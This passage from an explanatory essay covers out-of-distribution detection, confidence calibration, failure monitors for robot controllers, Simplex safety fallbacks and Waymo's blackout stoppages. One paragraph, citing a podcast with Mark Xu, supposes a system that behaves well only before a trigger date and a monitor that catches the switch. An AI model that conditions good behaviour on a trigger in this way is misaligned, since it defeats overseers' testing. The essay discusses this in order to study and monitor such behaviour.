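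If the score for "background" exceeds the score for "person" by α, confidence in "background" is 88% at α = 2 and 99.995% at α = 10, although the input has only moved further from the data. The proof has exceptions, such as when two labels have identical weights in the last region, but these should be very rare in trained networks. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks don't have this problem. Their response fades with distance from the training examples, so they approach equal confidence in all labels.

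Photographs can't get brighter without limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The researchers ran a test with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images, typically by a factor of about 8, until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. When they then cut the values back to the normal range, confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of the images. The effect was milder for real photographs. The network's average confidence was 80% on pictures of house numbers, for which it had no correct label, compared with 95% on its own test images.

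Kang and colleagues found that image networks often drift towards a constant guess. This is consistent with the theorem, because their images stayed within the normal range. The finding doesn't make confidence a useful warning sign for the patrol robot, because the robot's constant guess could be "no person" with 95% confidence.

Confidence can also be misleading on familiar images. A network is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration can get worse even as a network makes fewer mistakes. The main remedy it recommends is temperature scaling, which divides every score by one number T that engineers choose using held-out data. With T = 5, scores of 10 and 0 become 2 and 0, so the confidence falls from 99.995% to 88% and the chosen label stays the same.

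Temperature scaling is fitted on held-out data that usually come from the same source as the training data, so the correction may not carry over to other data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared many methods for estimating uncertainty on shifted data. Both accuracy and calibration deteriorated, according to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). With two labels, temperature scaling also leaves the images in the same order of confidence, so it can't make an unfamiliar image stand out.

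### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

An OOD detector scores each input and flags any that score below a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar test images pass. They report the FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. Another common measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

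The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the network's confidence in its chosen label. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it works better than one might expect, because confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, even when it is far too high. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of unrelated scenes, but the score still separated these from familiar images with an AUROC of 95%.

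Softmax discards the overall level of the scores. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep it by using the negative energy:

−E(x) = log[exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

Scores of 10 and 0 and scores of 3 and −7 both give a confidence of 99.995%, but the negative energy is about 10 in the first case and 3 in the second. Averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images, using negative energy instead of confidence lowered the FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 network from 51% to 33%. Negative energy can still have the problem that Hein and colleagues found, because the highest score can grow without limit far from the data.

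Another approach looks at the network's features, the list of numbers φ(x) that it computes just before the label scores. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average features μ_c of the training images with each label c. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average:

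M(x) = max over c of −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. If one feature typically varies by 1 and another, unrelated feature by 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance when it is in the first feature and 25 when it is in the second. With the threshold set so that 95% of CIFAR-10 images passed, this score detected 54.5% of house-number images, compared with 32.5% for the maximum softmax probability. Making a small calculated change to each image and using features from several layers raised the score's detection rate to 96.4%.

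Density models, which don't need labels, estimate an image's probability density p(x) under the training distribution, and a detector can flag images with a low density. However, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that a model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave higher densities to house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. It averaged 2.389 bits per dimension on house numbers and 3.464 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and fewer bits mean a higher density. Over an image's 3,072 dimensions, the average difference is about 3,300 bits, which corresponds to a density about 10^994 times as high. Two other kinds of density model had the same problem.

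To see how this can happen, suppose 3,072 pixel values vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest for a flat image in which every value is zero, but the distribution practically never produces anything close to it. Images whose values vary half as much are closer to that flat image, so they have a higher density than the distribution's own samples. Nalisnick and colleagues likewise trace the result partly to the variances of the two sets of images. A dark, smooth tarp that fills much of the camera's view might therefore get a higher density than an ordinary picture of a cluttered yard.

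An autoencoder provides a related score, the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is its reconstruction of the image x. A small clue may barely change this score. If a boot sticking out from under a tarp covers 100 of 100,000 pixels, and the squared error on those pixels is ten times the usual amount, the total error rises by only 0.9%.

Engineers can also train several networks and check whether they agree, an approach that *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) applied to estimating uncertainty. The uncertainty of their averaged prediction has two parts:

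H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

H is the entropy, which for a choice between two labels ranges from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even split). If one network gives "person" 95% and another gives it 5%, the average is 50% and its entropy is 1 bit. Each network's entropy is 0.29 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.71. If both networks give 50%, the total is again 1 bit, but none of it comes from disagreement. In the yard, a network that learned the "upright" rule and one that learned the "warm" rule would disagree about the person under the tarp. If the stronger signal led every network to the "upright" rule, they would all give the same wrong answer.

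The last approach is to train on sample outliers, images that engineers collect to represent the unfamiliar. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) adds a second term to the training loss. For a classifier, the sum is usually:

average of l(f(x), y) over the training data + λ × average of l(f(x′), uniform) over the outliers

The second term rewards the network for spreading its probability evenly over all labels when it receives an outlier x′, and λ sets the weight of this term. Liu and colleagues used a similar method to give outliers a low negative energy, which reduced the FPR95 from 33% to 3.3%. But *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the best possible result of this energy training is equivalent to a classifier separating the training data from the chosen outliers. The method may therefore fail on unfamiliar images that don't resemble those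 outliers. When Hein and colleagues used noise images as outliers, their CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise dropped from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten labels, but its confidence on photographs of other kinds of objects stayed at 76%.

Suppose the tarp in the yard has an odd colour or pattern. Each score would flag it under different conditions:

| Score | Flags the odd-looking tarp if |
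|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | "Person" and "no person" have similar scores |
| Negative energy | All the label scores are low |
| Mahalanobis distance | The network's features reflect what is odd about it |
| Density | The image has an unusually low density, which a smooth tarp may not cause |
| Reconstruction error | The autoencoder reproduces the pattern or folds badly |
| Ensemble disagreement | The networks learned different rules for such shapes |
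| Training on sample outliers | It resembles the outliers that the engineers chose |

If the tarp looks exactly like ordinary rubbish, none of these scores helps, because each depends only on the image. Raising the threshold enough to flag a tarp with a person under it would also flag every empty tarp that looks the same.

### The base rate of real cases

A detector can perform well on a benchmark and still produce almost nothing but false alarms. Suppose one scene in 100,000 is relevant, meaning that it contains something like a person under a tarp. The detector flags 95% of relevant scenes and 5% of all others. In 100,000 scenes, it then raises on average:

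- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 correct alarms
- 99,999 × 0.05 ≈ 5,000 false alarms

If the robot checks one scene per second for ten hours a night, it raises about 1,800 false alarms a night and encounters a relevant scene about every third night. The gun-detection cameras had the same problem at a much lower assumed rate of false alarms. The 5% false-alarm rate comes from the usual benchmark threshold, which lets 95% of familiar images pass, so it isn't especially pessimistic.

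Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the scores of relevant scenes and of other scenes follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with 95% detection and 5% false alarms then has an AUROC of 99%, which would look excellent in a benchmark. If engineers lower the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000, the detector catches only about 16% of relevant scenes and still raises about six false alarms for every correct alarm.

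Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that the AUROC isn't ideal when one group is much larger than the other, so they also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of alarms that are correct. Neither figure shows how alarms are distributed over time. One odd puddle might trigger hundreds of alarms in a row, which a guard could dismiss together. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response, since slowing down for a second disrupts much less than calling a guard.

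### Limits on detection

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that better formulas can't fully solve these problems. Scores based on label probabilities measure how hard it is to choose between the known labels, and distances between features measure how unusual an image's features are. Both methods can miss an image from a new source if it is easy to label and has ordinary features, and both can flag a familiar image that is hard to label and has unusual features.

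In one experiment, researchers trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Likewise, if a patrol robot's recordings contain only empty tarps, training does little to make its network learn features that distinguish an occupied tarp from an empty one.

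The opposite mistake occurred with ImageNet photographs that showed several labelled objects. The networks gave them uncertain predictions, although they came from the same source as the training images. The AUROC for telling them apart from unfamiliar images was only about 60%. In a comparison of 14 networks trained on ImageNet, detection methods based on the networks' label scores accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar images as familiar at the usual threshold.

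To find out how much of the problem lay in the features, the researchers trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector would have. Even with features from the largest network tested, which was trained on an internet-scale image collection, the classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect on a difficult set of unfamiliar images. Real detectors did worse, partly because nobody can know in advance which features will matter. Using only the features best suited to one set of unfamiliar images improved the Mahalanobis score by over ten points on average, but features selected for one set could make detection worse on others.

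Adding an "anything else" label helps only if the training examples for it are well chosen. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else, assigned bottles and cans to the extra label but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice. Training on sample outliers improved the detection of most new kinds of object but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. A robot trained this way might be better at flagging strange objects but worse at recognising a person in fog.

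The paper also argues that ensembles and similar methods become less useful as training data grows. Enough data should leave little uncertainty about the right weights, so the networks stop disagreeing even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In an experiment that estimated the uncertainty in a network's last layer, detection got worse with more data. But the argument holds only if more data eventually narrows the possible rules to one. More recordings of the same kinds of scene in the yard would not do that, so the networks in an ensemble could still disagree about the tarp if training led them to different rules.

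Density models raise a problem of their own, because the probability that an image is unfamiliar depends on a ratio:

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

A density model estimates only how probable an input is under the training distribution. In one test, a density model of ImageNet features got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images as it was made less accurate.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in several settings, no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data from familiar examples alone. To see how this can happen, suppose two yards produce the same recordings, which occasionally include an image of a lumpy tarp. In one yard, unfamiliar scenes never look like that image, but in the other they often do. Any algorithm trained only on the recordings must treat the image the same way in both yards, so it will be wrong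 in at least one.

Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind their theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are also more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, which distinguishes uniform from non-uniform learnability. Under uniform learnability, one number of examples is enough for every problem of a given type. Under non-uniform learnability, a weaker requirement, the number can depend on the problem, and several negative results become positive. For the yard, such a guarantee could mean that some finite number of recordings is enough, without giving engineers a number they could rely on in advance.

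### Compression, prediction and internal mechanisms

In the forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, the critic who had objected that new things may compress well also considered a possible defence of the proposal to shut a robot down when its input compresses badly. If the compressed descriptions are short enough, the training data might cover nearly all of them, so the robot would have practised for anything that compresses well.

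The critic thought this still wouldn't be enough, because the compressed description might leave out details people care about, such as whether someone is under a tarp.

The participant who had made the proposal then suggested that the robot predict its next few frames, add up the differences between those predictions and what its sensors recorded, and stop if the total was unusually high. This might work better for the tarp than any score based on a single image, because a heap of rubbish doesn't normally move across a yard. But wind also moves tarps, so engineers would have to include windy nights in the training data to avoid constant alarms. The robot might then attribute a person's slow crawl to the wind.

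Another proposal, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is to look for unfamiliar processes inside the network. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, explained it in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Suppose a system checks the date before every action and behaves well only before day 50. If training ends on day 40, the check always gives the same result during training. A monitor that recorded this could raise an alarm when the result changed on day 50, before anyone knew what the system would do next. In the yard, the equivalent would be the first time that signs of an upright outline appeared without signs of a warm body, or the reverse.

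Xu expects false alarms to be manageable as long as new situations come from the same distribution as the training data. With a million harmless examples, a monitor that flags every new internal event should raise a false alarm about once in a million cases. That is far below 5%, but the estimate doesn't hold once the distribution changes. For example, a system trained only on dates before 2024 would trigger an alarm on New Year's Day 2024. Filan objected that useful responses to new events may also require new reasoning, and Xu accepted that this was a serious problem. The proposal also depends on a precise definition of a "mechanism", which was still a research problem at the time of the interview.

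### Predicting a robot's failure

An unfamiliar scene doesn't always make a robot fail. When Mahato and Ren changed the colours in the camera images that OpenVLA received, it succeeded in all 100 attempts. Oddly, it had succeeded in only 57 of 100 with unaltered images. An alarm triggered by unfamiliar colours would have interrupted it unnecessarily. Robots also fail in familiar scenes, so several research groups have built monitors that try to predict failure directly.

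Mahato and Ren's monitor applies a logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability, to the activity of one of OpenVLA's 32 internal layers at each step. They fitted it to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. When a black rectangle covered part of the camera image, the monitor distinguished steps within 15 steps of a failure from other steps with an AUROC of 97.2%. A simpler measure, how much the robot's actions changed when the image shifted slightly, scored 49.6%, no better than guessing.

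The monitor was much less useful as an alarm. On images with a shifted camera view, its AUROC fell to 68.9%. With unaltered images, it issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt, even though warnings were active for only 2.6% of the steps. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails with unaltered images too. The training and test runs also shared the same tasks and starting positions, so the 97.2% doesn't measure how well the monitor would work in new situations.

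Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, require two warning signs at the same time. Their monitor, FIPER, measures unfamiliarity with a pair of networks. The first, g, has random weights that never change. The second, h, learns to reproduce g's output on observations O from successful runs. The score is the difference between them:

s(O) = ‖h(O) − g(O)‖

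The difference between the outputs of g and h is small on familiar observations, where h has learned to match g, and tends to be large on unfamiliar ones, where h has not been trained.

FIPER's other warning sign is uncertainty in the controller's choice of action. The controller generates a batch of possible action sequences for the same observation, and FIPER measures the entropy of those actions. Variance would be misleading because it can be high even when the robot has two equally good options, such as passing an obstacle on either side. The entropy is 1 bit if half the actions fall into one narrow range and half into another, however far apart the ranges are, and 4 bits if the actions are spread evenly over 16 ranges.

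FIPER adds up each score over a short period and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. It sets the thresholds from a small number of successful runs, using a statistical method called conformal prediction, and needs no examples of failures. Engineers can limit the chance of a false alarm during a whole successful run, which is much stricter than applying the same limit to each image. This limit is guaranteed only if later successful runs resemble those used to set the thresholds. Across five simulated and real environments, FIPER was the most accurate and the fastest of the methods Römer and colleagues compared.

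Agia describes another monitor, Sentinel, which checks whether a robot's successive plans are consistent. Controllers that use action chunking often plan more actions than they carry out before planning again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the plans for the same moment differ sharply, the robot may be behaving erratically. Sentinel also uses a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text, to check whether the robot is making progress on its task. This can detect a robot that moves smoothly but achieves nothing. Römer and colleagues object that such models are too slow to predict failures early, and that plans can also differ when a robot is just choosing between two good options.

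A newer method builds the monitor into the controller. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EQC*, train an energy function that, unlike the energy score for images, is higher for better actions. The controller starts with random actions and improves them in K steps, each of which moves them in the direction that raises the energy. Training on demonstrations also determines how much energy the actions should still have to gain at each stage. The warning score is the average deviation from that expectation:

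U = (1/K) × Σ |actual remaining gain − expected remaining gain|

Both gains are relative to the squared distance between the random starting actions and the final ones. If U stays above a threshold for several plans in a row, a human expert takes over. The built-in monitor doesn't seem to reduce performance. On LIBERO-Plus, a version of the π0 controller trained this way averaged a 65.8% success rate, against 53.6% for the ordinary version.

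These monitors could all miss the car's failure on the service road. A car that has learned to drive over debris may produce steady, consistent actions and make normal progress as it approaches the tarp. FIPER would then raise no alarm even if it detected that the scene was unfamiliar, because the actions would show too little uncertainty. The thresholds also depend on which runs count as successful. If success means only that the car reached its destination, a run in which it drove over an occupied tarp would qualify.

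## What a controller can do when it does not recognise the situation

A car can brake for a lump under a tarp even if no detector has flagged the scene as unfamiliar and the software rates "debris" as the most likely label. The right action depends on both which label is more likely and how much harm each mistake would cause.

Let p be the probability that the lump is a person. Suppose needless braking costs 1 unit, hitting a person costs 10,000, and braking in time prevents the collision. The expected costs are:

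- driving on: 10,000 × p
- braking: 1 × (1 − p)

Braking has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. If the software gives "debris" a probability of 99.9%, p is 0.1%, and the expected loss is 10 units for driving on and about 1 for braking. The car should brake, although 999 of every 1,000 such stops will be needless.

The threshold depends on the penalty for each action. If a lorry is following so closely that hard braking carries a penalty of 100 units, the threshold for braking hard rises to about 1%. If easing off early carries a penalty of only a tenth of a unit, the threshold for easing off falls to 0.001%. At 60 metres, slowing down gently is therefore often the best response to an unidentified lump.

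Estimating p is hard. In the earlier example, temperature scaling lowered a network's confidence from 99.995% to 88%, which would be enough to change the decision from driving on to braking. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 such lumps are people, engineers would need to check about 30,000 of them and find that none is a person.

### Detecting obstacles without naming them

Engineers can avoid estimating such small probabilities by making the car brake for anything solid in its path. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains why this requires no labels. If M obstacles occupy the regions O₁, …, O_M, a path is free of collisions when it stays outside their union, O₁ ∪ … ∪ O_M. The car needs to know which space is occupied, but not whether a person or a crate occupies it. Labels still help it predict movement and plan a smooth drive.

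Their safety system uses a lidar algorithm that separates the ground from everything else and groups the remaining points by their geometry. It contains no learned weights, so the researchers could work out which obstacles it is guaranteed to detect:

y ≥ ax + b

Here y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Suppose a is 0.01 and b is 10 cm. The algorithm will then detect a person crawling under a tarp, 50 cm high, from up to 40 metres away, and a person lying flat, 25 cm high, from up to 15 metres. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, with no delay, can stop within 15 metres from about 52 km/h. Its makers can use that speed as the limit on roads where people might be lying down.

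Bansal and colleagues also reviewed four fatal collisions that had public investigation reports. In three, the software failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash cushion. In the fourth, evidently the Tempe crash, the software ignored a pedestrian because its label for them kept changing. Four cases are too few to show how common such faults are, but a car doesn't need to label any of these obstacles correctly to avoid it.

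A controller that brakes for anything it does not recognise will sometimes brake needlessly, because it responds to an empty tarp the same way as to one with a person under it. False alarms can also lead developers to weaken the protection, as Uber did when it delayed its emergency braking.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce needless braking by letting the safety system use the learned software's estimate of where the lanes are. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores any beyond that. The paper proves that this preserves the original guarantee when only the learned obstacle detector fails, because finding lanes doesn't depend on finding obstacles.

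If both fail, the new link to the lane estimate adds some risk. If each fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each connection in the software, the chance of unsafe behaviour is 75% with no safety system, 50% with the original one and 62.5% with the version that uses lanes. On an unmarked service road, a mistaken lane estimate could cause the system to assign the person under the tarp to the wrong zone.

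Both versions of the guarantee assume that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. Neither covers a person crawling across the road, or a flooded road, which has no height for the lidar algorithm to detect.

### A simple controller that takes over

These systems are examples of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a co-author of both papers, pioneered for control systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

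- a high-performance controller, here the learned one, which does the job but comes with no guarantee of safety
- a safe controller, which typically performs a simple operation such as stopping
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, and be simple enough for engineers to verify. It doesn't have to match the learned controller's abilities, so a program that can only brake could be a good safe controller even though it couldn't drive a taxi.

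The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still succeed. Engineers define a set of safe states. In each state, the safe controller has an action that leads to another state in the set. If the car starts in this set and the monitor blocks every action that would take it outside, the car stays there.

For example, a car travelling at 40 km/h needs about 8.8 metres to stop and covers 1.1 metres between decisions. If an obstacle is 12 metres ahead, the learned controller can keep its speed for two more steps, which brings the car to 9.8 metres from the obstacle. A third step would leave only 8.7 metres, so the monitor overrides the controller and brakes at 9.8 metres. It does this regardless of whether the network has classified the obstacle as debris or the scene is unfamiliar.

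The car doesn't always have to stop. In *Synergistic Simplex*, the monitor sends the obstacle's position to the learned planner and requests a new plan. The car brakes only if the new plan also fails the safety check, so it might steer round the tarp instead. The end-to-end driving network in the main experiments couldn't accept the obstacle's position as a constraint, so the researchers tested this feature separately with a different planner.

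Simplex can't protect someone the monitor fails to detect, such as a person lying too flat to reach the lidar algorithm's minimum height. It also can't help when the car is already outside the safe set. If someone rolls out from behind a parked truck five metres ahead, the brakes can only reduce the speed of the impact.

### When stopping blocks an ambulance

A car that brakes and stays stopped becomes an obstacle itself. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog.

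*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account and includes figures that Waymo disclosed. The 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually drove on. The city assumes that someone had to retrieve the car in as many as 64 cases.

The fire department recorded three incidents. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third car to make room for more crews. A Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's records are consistent with this, but the city believes they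 undercount the problem because its staff were busy with the emergency. The city also says the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

The braking calculation assumed that a needless stop does 1 unit of harm. A stop that delays an ambulance could lead to someone's death, and a car's cameras can't show whether an ambulance will need the road ten minutes later. Each stop also does more harm when hundreds of cars stop at once, because drivers can no longer go round by another street. The problem recurred in November 2026, when Waymo cars stopped in flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

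### Asking a person for help

Plaut recommends that a system ask for help when it is uncertain and act cautiously until help arrives. A car 20 metres from the tarp at 40 km/h would reach it in less than two seconds, which is too little time for a remote worker to study the scene, so the car has to brake before asking for help. Unlike constant supervision, this approach lets one person look after many machines, provided they don't all need help at the same time.

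Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, 40 in total. If 20 requests arrive each minute, there is hardly any queue. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach a worker. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported in March that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, pointed out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so answering one car's request might not be enough to get it moving.

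Phil Koopman, the safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues nearly the opposite, that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without the extra check.

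Waymo has both improved its staffing for major incidents and given its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. The 7,000 crossings offer some support for Riggs's position, but they don't show that the cars would have been equally safe at the junctions where they requested a check, which were presumably less clear.

People on the street also need to reach the company. During the power cut, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A California law requires that, by July 2026, such lines connect emergency workers to a human operator within 30 seconds. The law doesn't shorten the separate queue of requests from cars.

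A remote worker can answer promptly and still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms, then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it. There was no crash, but the car would have obeyed the law if it had stayed stopped.

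The system also has to request help at the right time. Plaut reports a test in CoinRun, the game with the moved coin, where the controller could hand over to an expert for the rest of the level. Elaborate detectors of unfamiliar input, including an ensemble, did no better than choosing at random at the start of each level whether to hand over. One of the two best methods handed over with a fixed probability at every step, which worked because a controller that had run past the coin stayed in the level longer and so had more chances to hand over. Plaut cautions that this depends on the wrong goal being harmless until the handover. The method would therefore do little for a car that drives over the tarp before handing over.

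### Adapting during use

A controller could also change its behaviour to suit the new conditions. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) tested this on a simulated two-legged walker controlled from camera images. Making the walker's torso three or five times as heavy reduced the controller's average score to about 26, but it still scored above 900 after changes to friction or damping.

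A simple detector fitted to ordinary runs identified the heavier torso with an AUROC of at least 99%, and it also worked for torso masses that Zhao hadn't used for calibration. Correcting the walker's movements was much harder. Retraining the main controller lowered its score under ordinary conditions by 20 to 50 points, and adding one general correction lowered it by 410.

The best method left the original controller unchanged and trained a small extra network for each known type of shift, which adjusted the controller's actions to resemble those from the more successful attempts. Over 30 runs in each condition, it raised the average score by 5 to 8 points, a small but reliable gain. When Zhao reduced the gearing of the walker's motors instead, the same method lowered the score by 17 points, though this could have been chance.

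Zhao explains that an unfamiliarity score doesn't specify which joint to move, in which direction or how far. This matters less for the car, because braking is a reasonable first response to many kinds of surprise. The detection result may overstate how well the car would recognise an unfamiliar situation, since a torso five times as heavy affects the walker's whole movement, while a tarp may fill only a small part of an image.

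Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, had more success with faulty sensors. They trained several networks to control the same robot but gave each network a different random selection of the sensor readings. If one sensor fails, the networks that don't use it should still choose sensible actions.

Each network outputs an action and a variance, which is larger when the network is less certain. The system combines the actions one at a time:

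new action = old action + k × (next network's action − old action)

k = old variance / (old variance + next network's variance)

If the combined action so far is 10 with a variance of 1, and the next network proposes 0 with a variance of 9, k is 0.1 and the result is 9. The system needs no expert. After every step, it adjusts all the networks to bring their actions closer to the combined one, and gives the least certain networks the most weight in this adjustment.

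In their main test, Lemmel and colleagues added a constant error to one joint-angle reading of a simulated four-legged robot. None of the ensembles of networks controlling it could walk any more, and none recovered with learning switched off. With learning switched on, ensembles whose networks each received 50% or 70% of the readings returned close to their original performance over 100 episodes, but an ensemble whose networks all received every reading did not. After a complete sensor failure, the 50% ensemble partly recovered. The researchers tested only single faults in simulation, and have not yet tested mixed faults in several sensors or a physical robot.

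The method relies on the unaffected networks having higher confidence than the others. If most of the car's networks classify the tarp as debris with high confidence, the combined action will be to drive on, and the updates will train any network that disagrees to make the same mistake. A network that received only thermal images might detect the person, but its confidence would need to be high enough to outweigh the rest. The car also has to learn during a single approach to the tarp, whereas the simulated robot had 100 episodes.

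### Cameras and human reviewers

A surveillance camera has no equivalent of braking. If its software does nothing, a person under a tarp goes unreported, and if it raises an alarm, a human reviewer has to check the footage. A patrol robot can drive closer or view the tarp from another side, but a fixed camera can't, so it relies on the reviewer.

A guard who spends 20 seconds checking each alarm would need the entire ten-hour shift for the 1,800 false alarms a night in the earlier base-rate example. The 0.01% threshold for braking doesn't suit alarms that a guard has to check, because each extra alarm leaves less time for the others.

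Suppose the guard has time to check only 300 alarms a night. If engineers raise the threshold to stay within that limit, the detector's catch rate falls from 95% to about 81%, assuming the same two bell curves as before. The guard would still see about 1,000 false alarms for every true one. If the guard wrongly dismisses one true alarm in five, perhaps because the only visible sign is a slight movement under the cloth, the camera and guard together find only about 65% of the people under tarps.

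## Training for robustness: more varied data, simulation and larger models

Fallbacks would matter much less if the car and the robot recognised a person under a tarp. The most serious objection to the whole argument is that, if training is broad enough, machines will rarely encounter anything outside the training distribution, and it will matter less and less that use brings new kinds of situation.

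Engineers can broaden training in several ways, and each relies on an assumption about how new situations will differ from old ones.

### Four methods and what they assume

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples and keeps their original answers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) cropped and flipped their training photographs, shifted the colours at random and turned about one in ten grey. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describes augmentation as "feature removal", because a network that has to give the same answer whatever the colour can't rely on colour. If every blue tarp in the recordings had a person under it, random recolouring would stop the network from using blue as a sign of a person.

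The method assumes that the alteration doesn't change the right answer. Randomly changing the temperature scale of thermal images could violate this assumption, because warmth may be the only sign of a person under a tarp. Engineers also have to guess which features to remove.

Randomised simulation, often called domain randomisation, trains a controller in a simulator that picks new lighting, textures, camera positions, friction and other settings for each run. If ξ stands for the settings and θ for the network's weights, training aims to

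minimise over θ: average over ξ of loss(θ, ξ)

Training in randomized simulations assumes that the real world will fall within the range of settings simulated. If a simulator randomized the colour of every tarp but never put a person under one, the car wouldn't learn to stop for a person under a tarp.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes a test of this kind of training. The researchers gave the robot controller π0.5 extra training on eight simulated tasks, with ten demonstrations per task and five types of change. They then tested it on other tasks with the same types of change:

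| Type of change | Success before extra training | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Object moved | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Target location moved | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Obstacle in the arm's path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Camera moved | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Robot's own position changed | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

Obstacles account for more than two thirds of the average gain, which would be about 9 points instead of 22 without them. The extra training covered the same types of change as the tests, though not the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how the controller would cope with a type it had never practised. In the same study, additional training on altered scenes from LIBERO-Plus, the earlier benchmark, did not improve the controller OpenVLA-OFT's results in tests with fixed changes. Its success rate was 59.2% with that training and 59.3% without it.

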